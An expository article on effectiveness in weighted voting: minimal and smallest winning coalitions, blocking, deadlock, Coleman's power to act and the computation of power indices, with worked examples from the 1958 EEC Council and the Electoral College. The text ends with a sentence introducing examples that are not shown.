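# Effectiveness in weighted voting: the smallest winning coalition, the power to act, and the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

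## Weighted votes, quotas and what it means for a body to be effective

In weighted voting, some members of a group cast more votes than others. Shareholders at a company's annual meeting have one vote per share. Governments also cast weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund, as do the American states in the Electoral College, where a candidate needs 270 electoral votes to become president. A parliament is a weighted body too if each party votes as a bloc, with its number of seats as its weight. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) analyses the Greek parliament this way.

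Such a body is effective to the extent that it can reach decisions. The two main measures of this are the smallest number of members who can pass a proposal together and the share of all possible groups of members that can pass one. A body can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A weighted rule is completely described by each member's weight, which is the number of votes that member casts, and the quota, which is the total a proposal needs to pass. The usual shorthand is [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota. A coalition is any set of members. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) explains it as the people who happen to vote yes, so they need not have made a pact. A coalition wins if its weights add up to the quota or more, and otherwise it loses. Because there is no other outcome, Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, could treat voting bodies as games in which each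 coalition has either all the power or none. Designers normally set the quota above half the total weight so that two opposing sides can never both win.

Weights are a poor guide to members' power. *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) gives the example of three members with 34, 33 and 33 votes and a quota of 60. Any two of them win together and none wins alone, so the extra vote gives the first member no advantage, and the rule is the same as majority voting among three equals. Two rules with different weights and quotas are the same rule if the same coalitions win under both. It is therefore more useful to look at the winning coalitions, which one can list in full for a small body.

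### The Council of 1958

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six member states. Their ministers met in a Council, and Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* set each state's weight for decisions by qualified majority. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of seventeen. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed twelve votes to pass. This rule, written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], stayed in force until the Community took in new members at the start of 1973.

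An abstention added nothing towards the twelve votes needed, so it had the same effect as a vote against. Each state therefore either votes yes or does not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible coalitions of the six states, counting the empty one.

| States voting yes | Coalitions of that size | Winning | Which ones win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 22 | 0 | None; two large states have only 8 votes |
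| 3 | 20 | 1 | France, Germany and Italy |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | The three large states with any one other (3); two large states with Belgium and the Netherlands (3) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | All of them |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Everybody |
| Total | 64 | 14 | |

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, arrive at the same fourteen, about 22% of the 64.

Luxembourg belongs to seven of the fourteen winning coalitions, and each of those seven would still have the twelve votes it needs without Luxembourg. To turn a losing coalition into a winning one, Luxembourg would have to join a group holding exactly eleven votes, but the other five states all have even weights, so no group of them can hold eleven. Luxembourg looked rather well treated, with a quarter of Germany's votes and, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński point out, about a two-hundredth of its population. But the rule [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1,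 0], which gives Luxembourg a weight of zero, has exactly the same winning coalitions. Game theorists call such a member a dummy, or a null player. When the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark joined, the governments gave Luxembourg a second vote.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński say flatly that Luxembourg's vote had no power. That is a little too strong, because the twelve-vote rule in this well-known example was one of several the Council used in 1958, and it covered only proposals from the Commission. For other decisions by qualified majority, the Treaty required twelve votes *and* at least four states in favour. France, Germany and Italy could not pass these decisions alone, and Luxembourg could be the fourth state they needed. This rule has thirteen winning coalitions instead of fourteen, and Luxembourg's vote is decisive in one of them. (The weighted rule [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1] has the same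 winning coalitions.) Luxembourg's vote also counted where the Treaty called for a simple majority of states or for unanimity.

### Minimal and smallest coalitions

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. The Council had four. One consisted of France, Germany and Italy, and the other three each consisted of two of these states together with Belgium and the Netherlands. Each coalition had exactly twelve votes, the number needed to win.

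A smallest winning coalition is one with the fewest members, and that number is written L. For this Council L is three, and only one of the four minimal winning coalitions is that small. The coalition of France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands is minimal because it would no longer win if any member left, but it has four members. A smallest winning coalition is always minimal, since otherwise a member could leave and make a smaller one. But a minimal winning coalition may not be the smallest when weights are unequal enough for a few heavy members to replace a larger number of light ones.

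When each member has one vote and any k members can pass a proposal, every minimal winning coalition has exactly k members, so every minimal winning coalition is also a smallest one. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, proves that every rule that treats its members interchangeably lets any k members pass a proposal, for some fixed k. People used to committees of equals can easily treat the two terms as synonyms, which leads to mistakes in a weighted body.

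### Blocking and deadlock

Blocking a proposal takes fewer votes than passing one. A coalition blocks if the members outside it cannot reach the quota. Germany and Belgium hold six votes, which leaves eleven for everyone else, one short of the quota, so the two can block a proposal together. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg hold five, which leaves twelve, so the three smaller states cannot stop a Commission proposal that the three larger ones want.

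Aziz (2009) uses this definition in *Algorithmic and complexity aspects of simple coalitional games*. Under it, a winning coalition normally blocks as well, because its opponents cannot win. *Block Design Games* and the work on the Greek parliament use an older, narrower definition, in which a blocking coalition can prevent a decision but cannot make one, meaning that neither it nor the members outside it can win. The Council had 50 blocking coalitions in Aziz's sense, of which 14 could also win, leaving 36 in the narrower sense. Aziz's definition is useful for asking how few members can stop a proposal, while the narrower one identifies the coalitions that produce deadlock.

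Deadlock is a division of the members in which neither side has enough votes to carry its proposal. Suppose Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands want one price for wheat, while France, Italy and Luxembourg want another. The first group has eight votes and the second has nine. Neither has the twelve needed to pass its price, so the Council keeps the existing one.

In a contrasting case, only Belgium and Luxembourg want a new price, and the other four members want a different one. The first proposal fails by three votes to fourteen, but the four could pass their own price that same afternoon, so the Council is still able to decide. A record showing only that a proposal failed to reach twelve votes would not distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the Council could not decide.

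Each of the 64 coalitions has a complement, the set of states left over, so the coalitions pair off into 32 ways of dividing the Council into two sides (one of them being everybody against nobody). One side has the required twelve votes in 14 of these divisions, and neither side does in the other 18. More than half of the possible divisions are therefore deadlocks, even though three of the six members can pass a proposal. Governments do not split at random, and some of these deadlocks may hardly ever have occurred, but the count shows that a rule can have a small L and still leave plenty of room for deadlock.

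A voting rule can be designed to prevent deadlock. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) calls a rule "balanced" if exactly one side wins however the members divide. Simple majority voting in a committee of five is balanced. The Electoral College is nearly balanced, since with 538 votes and a quota of 270, only a 269 to 269 split leaves both sides short. The Council had a quota of twelve votes out of seventeen, about 71%, so both sides fell short whenever the larger had eleven votes or fewer.

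### Two measures, several names

The idea of measuring the smallest winning coalition came from electrical engineering. Engineers studied devices that switch on when a weighted sum of inputs reaches a threshold, which is the same mathematics as a weighted vote, and they were the first to consider the "length" and "width" of such a function. Aziz takes the game-theoretic versions of these terms from a book by Ramamurthy. Length is the size of the smallest winning coalition, and width is the size of the smallest blocking coalition. Aziz regards length as a sign, "in a sense", of how easily a body can change the status quo, a qualification that those eighteen deadlocks justify.

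The sociologist James Coleman proposed the other measure. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) examined every possible voting subset, counting each once, to determine how much power the rules gave the body as a whole. He concluded that the original structure of the United Nations Security Council left it nearly immobilised and that enlarging it made things worse. Later writers define the "power of a collectivity to act" as the number of winning coalitions divided by the number of all coalitions, which is 14/64 for the EEC Council of 1958. Coleman thought that analysing the rules could help predict behaviour but was not enough on its own.

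Later writers kept Coleman's ratio but renamed it, not very consistently. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) define it as the "efficiency" of a voting system, then report an "effectiveness" of 16.6% for a rule of their own. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2007) calls it "decision-making efficiency", the probability that the body would approve an issue picked at random. *Invariably Suboptimal* (Kirsch and Langner, 2008) uses both "efficiency" and "effectiveness" for the same quantity. Kirsch's 2017 paper has "effectiveness" in its title and "efficiency" in its formal definition, which is broader than Coleman's because it allows some coalitions to be more likely than others. It gives Coleman's ratio when all are equally likely. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) calls the ratio the "Coleman efficiency index". None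 of these terms refers to length, so a claim that a voting rule is "effective" means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on Coleman's ratio or on length.

An imaginary parliament from Życzkowski and Słomczyński's 2004 paper shows why the choice of measure matters. Party A has 42 seats, B has 24, C has 20 and D has 14, and a bill needs more than half of the hundred votes. A can win with any one partner, or the other three can win without A. The length, which is the size of the smallest winning coalition, is therefore two. Eight of the sixteen possible coalitions win, so Coleman's ratio is one half. Then B breaks up, with half of its members joining A and the rest dividing equally between C and D, which leaves A with 54 seats, C with 26 and D with 20. Życzkowski and Słomczyński use the example to show that C gained six seats but lost all its influence. The breakup also reduces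 the length from two to one, because A can now pass any bill alone. But Coleman's ratio is still one half, since four of the eight possible coalitions win, even though a single party now controls a parliament that used to need bargains.

### Why designers do not simply want more of it

A rule that let any member pass anything would be the most effective, but effectiveness is not all that matters. Kirsch and Langner note that a higher Coleman's ratio makes the status quo easier to change and a change harder to block. For the Council of the European Union, they argue, the ratio should not be so high that a small majority of states dominates a big minority, nor so low that the Union cannot decide anything. Życzkowski and Słomczyński raise another concern about the draft European constitution of 2003. They suggest that if majorities in the Council form too easily, the Council loses importance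 to the Commission, which drafts the proposals, and to the European Parliament, which also votes on them.

The danger is more direct with the head count, L. Aziz considers an outsider who wants to bribe enough members to be sure of a win but doesn't know how any of them mean to vote. If every member has the same price, the least the outsider can pay is L times that price. L members are also enough if they are honestly persuaded or agree among themselves. When L was three, three governments could settle a matter for all six.

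Where it applied, the Treaty's four-state condition stopped France, Germany and Italy from carrying a vote on their own. They needed at least one smaller state, so L, the size of the smallest winning coalition, rose from three to four. The condition removed only one winning coalition, so Coleman's measure of the power to act fell from 14/64 to 13/64.

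## The smallest winning coalition and how to compute it

One can find the smallest winning coalition in the Council of 1958 by listing all 64 coalitions and checking each one. This soon becomes impractical for larger bodies, because each new member doubles the number of coalitions. The Electoral College, with 51 members (the fifty states and the District of Columbia), has more than two million billion. Under a rule with one set of weights and one quota, one can find the smallest winning coalition without listing them all.

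Write N for the set of all n members, w(S) for the combined weight of a coalition S, and W for the total weight of the whole body. Then:

- L is the smallest number of members in any coalition S with w(S) ≥ q.
- B is the smallest number of members in any coalition S with W − w(S) < q.

W − w(S) is the weight of the members outside S, so S blocks if its own weight is more than W − q.

### Adding from the heaviest down

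We find L by sorting the members from heaviest to lightest and adding up their weights until the sum reaches the quota. L is the number of members added. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because each step takes the heaviest member left and no later step undoes that choice. Greedy procedures often give wrong answers, so this one needs a proof.

Suppose the k heaviest members reach the quota and the k − 1 heaviest do not. Any other coalition of k − 1 members weighs no more than the k − 1 heaviest, because its heaviest member weighs no more than the body's heaviest, its second heaviest no more than the body's second heaviest, and so on. It therefore misses the quota too. So does any smaller coalition, because weights are never negative. The smallest winning coalition therefore has k members, so L = k. Aziz gives the same procedure with a shorter version of this argument.

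B is computed by the same sum, except that one keeps adding weights until the total exceeds W − q. If all the weights are whole numbers, the total must reach at least W − q + 1. B is therefore the L of another rule, which Aziz calls the dual, with the same weights and a quota of W − q + 1.

For the Council, with its weights of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the running totals are 4, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 17. The third total reaches the quota of 12, so L = 3. Since W − q = 17 − 12 = 5 and the second total is the first to exceed 5, B = 2. Nine pairs of states could block, made up of any two large states or any large state with Belgium or the Netherlands.

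If two opposing sides can never both win, every winning coalition also blocks, so B cannot be greater than L. The inequality L + B ≤ n + 1 always holds. Any coalition of n − B + 1 members leaves only B − 1 members outside it, too few to block, so it wins. L is therefore at most n − B + 1.

If each member has one vote, L + B is exactly n + 1, because L = q and B = n − q + 1. Under strict majority the quota is the first whole number above n/2, so L is n/2 rounded down, plus 1, and B is n/2 rounded up. A committee of five therefore has L = B = 3, while a committee of six has L = 4 and B = 3, since three members can force a tie. (Aziz's thesis gives the two formulas the other way round, which is correct if exactly half the votes are enough.) For the Council, L + B was only five, compared with seven for six equal members, because the smallest coalitions that could pass or block a proposal could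 be formed from the same few heavy states.

### What moves L and B

Two simple bounds often determine L without sorting the weights. No member weighs more than w1, the largest weight, so L members hold at most L × w1 votes, and L must be at least q/w1. The k heaviest members have an average weight at least as high as the whole body's, so together they hold at least kW/n votes. This is enough to win once k reaches nq/W, so L is at most nq/W, rounded up. A body that requires 71% of its votes therefore never needs more than 71% of its members, apart from rounding. For the Council the bounds are 12/4 = 3 and 6 × 12/17 = 4.2, so L had to be three, four or five. The same reasoning puts B above 5/4 and no higher than the first whole number above 6 × 5/17 = 1.8, so B is two.

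When the quota rises, L rises or stays the same, and B falls or stays the same. The table keeps the 1958 weights and varies the quota.

| Quota (of 17) | L | B | Winning coalitions (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 12 (actual) | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

As the quota rises from ten to twelve, L and B don't change, even though nearly half of the winning coalitions disappear. France, Germany and Italy together have twelve votes, enough to win at each of these quotas, and L reflects only that. At a quota of fourteen, each large state gets a veto.

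Concentrating the votes, by contrast, pushes L and B in the same direction. Suppose five shareholders have 20 votes each and a resolution needs 70. Then L = 4 and B = 2. If one of them buys five votes from each of the others, the weights become 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15. The largest shareholder and any two others can now pass a resolution, and the largest can block one alone, so L falls to 3 and B to 1. In general, moving votes from a lighter member to a heavier one never reduces any of the running totals, so it can never raise L or B. This is why blockchain researchers, who compute L under another name, read a low figure as a sign of concentrated control. Concentration has a mixed effect on the risk of deadlock, since fewer members need to agree to pass a resolution but fewer need to object to block one.

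### The Electoral College

Each state has as many electors as it has senators and representatives combined, so the weights change every ten years, after the census. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* gives the allocation for 2024 and 2028. The eleven largest states are California (54), Texas (40), Florida (30), New York (28), Illinois and Pennsylvania (19 each), Ohio (17), Georgia and North Carolina (16 each), Michigan (15) and New Jersey (14). Together they have 268 votes, two short of the 270 needed. Virginia's 13 bring the total to 281, so L = 12.

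Eleven states were enough to win in 2012, 2016 and 2020, when the same eleven held exactly 270 votes, according to an earlier table also titled *Distribution of Electoral Votes*. Under the allocation before that they held 271, according to *A Few States to Win*, a page from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two votes and Florida and North Carolina gained one each, but California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan each lost one. This net loss of two votes out of 538 raised L from eleven to twelve.

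B also rose from eleven to twelve. A group of states needs more than 538 − 270 = 268 votes to deny everyone else a majority, and the eleven largest used to have more than that but now have exactly 268. The other forty members, from Virginia down to Wyoming, now hold exactly 270 votes and could elect a president against the eleven largest. A winning coalition that needs every member can therefore have as few as twelve members or as many as forty.

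The calculation treats each state as a bloc. Maine and Nebraska choose some of their electors by congressional district, but splitting them up doesn't affect the largest states, so L and B stay the same. A more serious complication is that L is the fewest members that could win, regardless of whether they are likely to vote together. The twelve largest states include California and Texas, which have not voted for the same candidate since 1988. A candidate who loses Texas needs at least fourteen other states, and one who loses California needs at least fifteen.

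### When two conditions must both hold

Many bodies require a proposal to pass two tests, such as enough votes and enough population. This can make L much harder to find. Here is an invented body of six members:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 11 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 23 of 40 |
| Population (millions) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 25 of 32 |

The four members with the most votes (A, B, C and D) have only 15 million people, and the four most populous (C, D, E and F) have only twenty votes. Sorting members by votes or by population fails because those who help most with one condition help least with the other.

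Each member's votes and population in millions add up to 12, so any four members have a combined total of 48. The two quotas also add up to 48, so four members win only if they meet both exactly, with 23 votes and 25 million people. A, D, E and F do, and no other four do. Three members have a combined total of only 36 and cannot win, so L = 4. If the quotas change slightly, to 22 votes and 26 million people, four members need exactly 22 votes to win. No four have that, so L rises to five, even though three members are enough to meet the new vote quota on its own and four are enough to meet the new population quota on its own.

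So finding L here means finding out whether some four numbers on a list add up to a given target. We can turn any list and target into a voting rule this way, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows of such a method for this problem, and whether one can exist is the P versus NP question. Aziz proves that finding L is hard by a different route, showing that it is the same problem, apart from the names, as choosing the fewest items that meet two minimum requirements, which Dinic and Karzanov had already proved NP-hard.

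He also shows that linear programming can quickly find a winning coalition whose size is close to L. This method finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, and it is fast when fractions are allowed. Here each member may join the coalition to any extent between 0 and 1, and the program finds the smallest total membership that meets all m quotas. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, each member's share is either 0 or 1 or is fixed by one of the m quotas, so at most m members have fractional shares. Suppose that l members are fully in and some others are fractional. The smallest total membership is then more than l, so L must be at least l + 1. Rounding every fraction up to 1 still meets all the quotas and gives a coalition of at most l + m members, which is at most m − 1 members larger than the smallest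 one.

The error is zero with one condition and at most one member with two. An error of one occurs in the invented body, whose linear program has a corner solution with C, E and F fully in, B three-quarters in and D one-quarter in, for a total of 23 votes and 25 million people. Rounding up gives a coalition of five when four are enough. The error is always in this direction, so someone who used the method to decide how many members to win over would sometimes win over one too many but never too few. In a sizeable body one extra member makes little difference, and the hardness of computing L matters mainly to someone who needs the exact figure.

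Many real rules with several conditions avoid this difficulty. Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, points out that if a single ordering of the members sorts all the sets of weights, it also ranks the members by how useful they are to a coalition. The first k members in that ordering are then the best k on every condition, so L is the largest of the values found for each condition separately. A requirement for a minimum number of states is compatible with any ordering, because every state counts as one. For the Council decisions of 1958 that also needed four states, L was four, since the weighted vote alone required only three.

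The Council of the European Union under the Treaty of Nice is a larger example. With 27 members, a decision needed 255 of 345 votes, the support of fourteen states, and states with 62% of the population. *Extremal Coalitions for Influence Games Through Swarm Intelligence-Based Methods* (Riquelme, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) reports a computer search of all the coalitions, which took 44 minutes and found that L was fourteen, with 2,317 coalitions of that size. But L can be found by hand in about a minute. The larger states had at least as many votes as the smaller ones, so a single list ranks the states by both population and votes. Counting from the top, thirteen states are enough for the votes and six for the population, but the rule requires fourteen states, so L = 14. L is just as easy to compute for the double majority of states and population that later replaced this rule.

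B is easy to compute for any number of conditions, even if they rank the members differently. A coalition can block a proposal by defeating just one condition, so one finds B for each condition separately and takes the smallest. Under the Nice rule, it took four states to block on votes, fourteen on headcount and three on population, so B was three. Germany and two of the other three largest states were enough to block.

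### Why power indices are harder

L is easy to compute under a single weighted rule because only the heaviest members matter. The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when all coalitions are equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all orderings of the members in which adding that member's weight first brings the total to the quota. These measures of individual power have no such shortcut, because both require counting coalitions of any size in which the other members' total weight is close to the quota.

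It can be hard even to tell whether a member has any power. A member with one vote has power only if some of the other weights add up to exactly q − 1. This was easy to rule out for Luxembourg in 1958, because the other five weights were all even and q − 1 was odd, but in general it is the same kind of hard question as before. Aziz, Paterson and Leech, in *Combinatorial and computational aspects of multiple weighted voting games*, cite a proof by Matsui and Matsui that identifying powerless members is NP-hard under a single weighted rule. Calculating either index exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The Shapley–Shubik index is also hard to approximate. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, report that no fast method can guarantee a result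 within a constant factor of it unless P = NP, because such a method would have to distinguish zero power from a tiny positive amount, which is itself NP-hard.

In practice the indices are much easier to compute, because the difficulty comes from large weights. When the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, dynamic programming can count how many coalitions have each total without listing them. In 1958, for example, Belgium had two votes and the other five states had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. The count for those five starts with one coalition, the empty one, at a total of zero, and the states are then added one at a time. When a state of weight w is added, the new count at total t is the old count at t (coalitions without that state) plus the old count at t − w (coalitions with it). After all five are added, three coalitions have ten votes and three have eleven. These are the only ones that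 Belgium's two votes would turn from losing to winning, so Belgium is decisive in six of the 32 cases.

Adding each member takes one pass through a list about as long as the quota, q. For the Electoral College, that means roughly 51 × 270, or 14,000, additions instead of checking two million billion coalitions. Uno's version of the method computes the Banzhaf indices of all n members in time proportional to nq. The Shapley–Shubik indices take time proportional to n²q because the method must also track how many members each coalition has. Kakimura and Terai replace the repeated additions with fast polynomial multiplication, which reduces these times to n + q log q and nq log q, respectively.

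All these running times depend on the value of the quota. If every weight gains a digit, the list becomes ten times longer, which is a problem for a company with billions of shares. When there are few members, an algorithm by Klinz and Woeginger can be used instead. It splits the body into two halves and takes time proportional to n² × 2^(n/2), however large the weights are.

Dynamic programming can also find L when two conditions rank the members differently. It uses a table with a cell for every pair of totals, such as votes and population, and each cell records the fewest members who can produce that pair. L is the smallest entry among the cells whose totals meet both quotas. The table grows with the product of the quotas, so this works for two or three conditions with small numbers but quickly becomes impractical beyond that. Aziz and colleagues describe the equivalent table for counting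 coalitions, in which each cell holds a number of coalitions instead.

### Members who influence one another

So far a coalition has had only its own votes, but in a real body some members bring others along. *Social Influence as a Voting System* (Molinero, Riquelme and Serna, 2012) models this as an influence game, in which arrows of various strengths run between members and each member has a threshold. The coalition starts out in favour, and another member joins when the arrows from supporters to that member have a total strength of at least that member's threshold. Each new supporter may bring in others, and this continues until nobody else joins. The coalition wins if the final number of supporters reaches the quota.

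Their smallest example has four members, a, b, c and d, and a quota of three. Member a persuades c, and a and c together persuade d, which makes three votes, so a wins alone. Member b also wins alone, but c and d together lose. The smallest winning coalition therefore has one member (L = 1). If the four members had one vote each and no influence on one another, L would be 3. B is 2 in both cases.

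How hard L is to find depends on how easily members are persuaded. If influence is mutual and one convinced acquaintance is enough to convince anyone, a single supporter wins over everyone connected to them, directly or through others. Each connected group then behaves like one member whose weight is the number of people in it, and L can be found as in an ordinary weighted vote, by adding weights from the largest down. At the other extreme, where members join only when *all* their acquaintances have, Molinero and colleagues prove that computing L is NP-hard.

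The general case is harder than the case with two weighted conditions. The proof uses a game in which each member can deliver certain groups, and a proposal passes only when its supporters together deliver every group. L is then the smallest number of members who cover all the groups. Finding it is the set cover problem, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed multiple of the true minimum. Computing B is also NP-hard under influence, although it is easy under any number of weighted conditions.

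For a large body, then, one has to search for a small winning coalition without being sure of finding the smallest. Riquelme and colleagues did this for the European Parliament of 2021, which had 705 members and a quota of 353. They linked two members if they came from the same country or sat in the same political group, with a stronger link if they also belonged to the same national party. Members outside any group were linked to those of a similar ideology. A member became a supporter once links to existing supporters made up more than half of the total strength of that member's links. The search used particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial coalitions are repeatedly adjusted towards the best ones found so far. The smallest winning coalition it found had 213 members, 30% of the Parliament, who won over 145 more for a total of 358.

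Since every member has one vote, L would be 353 without influence. The 213 is only an upper bound on L in the model, because a smaller coalition may exist that the search missed. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. Riquelme and colleagues chose the strengths of the links themselves and did not estimate them from how members had voted, and in their model only supporters persuade anyone, while opponents sit and wait to be convinced. B, on the other hand, did not fall at all. The largest losing coalition that the search found had 330 members, but a smaller one won over enough others to finish with 352 supporters. The study does not identify these 352, but they would also lose if they had all been in favour from the start, and they could persuade nobody else. Any 353 members win by definition, so it still takes 353 members to block. (Riquelme and colleagues use "width" for the size of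 the largest losing coalition, here 352, where Aziz uses it for B.)

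## The chance that a proposal passes: Coleman's power to act and the risk of deadlock

Coleman's power to act, written A, is the share of all coalitions that win. It depends on every winning coalition, whereas L depends only on the heaviest members. For the Council of 1958, A was 14/64, or about 0.22.

Coleman proposed A in an argument with game theorists, which he published in its final form in 1971. Shapley and Shubik had treated a vote as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners share. Coleman thought this was the wrong model for most votes, as Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*. A body that passes a law commits all its members to an action, and the action determines what each of them gains or loses, so they have nothing to divide. Coleman made an exception for party conventions in the United States, where delegations that back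 the winning candidate can hope for a share of the jobs. He described the usual question as "the problem of controlling the action of the collectivity", in a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*.

If there is no prize to divide, members' power need not add up to a constant, and one can ask how much power the body has as a whole. The quota can also be below half, as when any one member of a group can raise a fire alarm. Every coalition then wins except the empty one, so A is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Under unanimity only the full membership wins, and A is 2⁻ⁿ. Coleman used the same contrast to explain why nuisances are hard to stop. Any one farmer along a stream can pollute it, so A is nearly 1 for pollution, but a collective decision to clean it up would probably need a majority. He did not treat a high A as good in itself. Lindner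 (2005) quotes him in *Preference Aggregation versus Truth-tracking* as saying that a body with more power to act also has more power to act against some of its own members.

A is also the probability that a proposal passes if every member tosses a fair coin to decide how to vote. Leech uses the coin toss to represent each member's right to vote either way, not to forecast votes. Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, defend this assumption with a bet. Suppose you will gain a million euros if a council passes a resolution and lose a million if it doesn't, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the members. Your expected gain is (2A − 1) million euros. For the Council of 1958, this is an expected loss of €562,500. How closely real votes resemble coin tosses is a separate, empirical question.

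### Counting the deadlocks

If two opposing sides can never both win, the share of divisions that end in deadlock is 1 − 2A. The 2ⁿ coalitions of any body, like the Council's 64, pair off into 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions. Each winning coalition decides one division, and no two decide the same one, so the share of divisions that one side wins is 2A and the rest end in deadlock. For the Council, the deadlocked share is 36/64, or 56%, which matches the earlier count.

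A therefore cannot be more than one half. Axenovich and Roy (2009), in *On the structure of minimal winning coalitions in simple voting games*, note that it equals one half only if every division has a winning side. If the quota is low enough for both sides to win, 2A counts some divisions twice, so the share of deadlocks is 1 − 2A plus the share of those divisions. In such a body, one side can pass a bill, the other can pass its opposite the next day, and the first can then bring the original bill back, a problem Felsenthal and Machover compare to ping-pong.

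Felsenthal and Machover measure a rule's bias towards the status quo with a resistance coefficient, R. If ω is the number of winning coalitions,

R = (2ⁿ⁻¹ − ω) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

The numerator is the number of deadlocks. The denominator is the number of divisions with at least one member on each side, which is every division except everybody against nobody. R is therefore the share of these divisions that end in deadlock. It is 18/31, or 0.58, for the Council, 0 for simple majority voting among an odd number of members with equal votes, and 1 for unanimity. R and 1 − 2A are almost equal in all but the smallest bodies.

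### The passage curve

Few proposals have exactly even support. The passage curve h(p) is the probability that a proposal passes when each member independently supports it with probability p. If Wₖ is the number of winning coalitions with k members, then

h(p) = Σ Wₖ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Engineers use the same formula for networks whose links work or fail at random. *The shape of the reliability polynomial of a hammock network* (2019) uses h(p) for the probability that working links connect one end of a network to the other. A set of links containing a route between the ends corresponds to a winning coalition, and a set whose removal cuts every route corresponds to a blocking coalition.

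For the Council the formula gives p³(1 − p)³ + 6p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. Luxembourg's vote never affected the outcome, so a shorter calculation that leaves it out gives the same result. A proposal passed if all three large states supported it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two of them supported it along with Belgium and the Netherlands, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) × p². The sum is h(p) = p³ + 3p⁴ − 3p⁵.

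The curve also gives the risk of deadlock when support is uneven. Suppose each member prefers the first of two rival proposals with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The first has enough votes with probability h(p) and the second with probability h(1 − p), so the probability of deadlock is 1 − h(p) − h(1 − p). For the Council this simplifies to 9p²(1 − p)².

| Support p | Proposal passes, h(p) | Neither rival proposal can pass |
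|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.372 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.559 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.758 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.07 |

A is the middle row, h(½), where the risk of deadlock is greatest. With 80% support a proposal passes about three times in four.

L is informative about proposals that hardly anybody wants, and B about proposals that nearly everybody wants. When p is close to 0, large coalitions of supporters are so unlikely that almost every success comes from a smallest winning coalition, and h(p) is roughly the number of those coalitions times p to the power L. The Council had one such coalition, with three members, so h(p) is roughly p³. At p = 0.1 this gives 0.0010, compared with an exact figure of 0.0013. When p is close to 1, nearly every failure comes from a smallest blocking coalition.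 The Council had nine blocking pairs, so the chance of failure is roughly 9(1 − p)². At p = 0.95 this gives 0.023, compared with an exact figure of 0.020.

One can also average the curve over all values of p instead of reading it at one point. Kirsch shows that this makes every *size* of coalition equally likely, from nobody to everybody, which is the assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index. The average is therefore the Shapley–Shubik counterpart of A. It represents a body that faces proposals of every degree of popularity and whose members tend to vote alike because they share the same p. For the Council, the average is 1/4 + 3/5 − 3/6 = 0.35. The average risk of deadlock is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30, a little over half the risk when members vote by coin toss.

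This average also has a practical meaning. *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process* considers somebody who signs up members one at a time in random order until they form a winning coalition. The expected number of members is

n + 1 − Σ Wₖ / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions with k members. This equals n + 1 times one minus the average of h. For the Council it is 7 × 0.65 = 4.55 states. In the luckiest order it takes L members, here three, and in the unluckiest it takes n − B + 1, here five. Since the expected number lies between these two, the average of h must lie between B/(n + 1) and 1 − L/(n + 1), or between 0.29 and 0.57 for the Council.

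### How much L reveals about A

L also limits A. Any coalition that contains a given smallest winning coalition also wins, whatever the other n − L members do. There are 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ such coalitions, so A is at least 2⁻ᴸ. Every winning coalition has at least L members, so A is at most the probability that n fair coin tosses give L or more heads. For the Council, with n = 6 and L = 3, the limits are 8/64 and 42/64. Since A also cannot exceed one half, we can conclude from L = 3 only that the share of divisions that are deadlocks is between zero and three quarters.

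Real rules can reach both limits, as four bodies of five members show.

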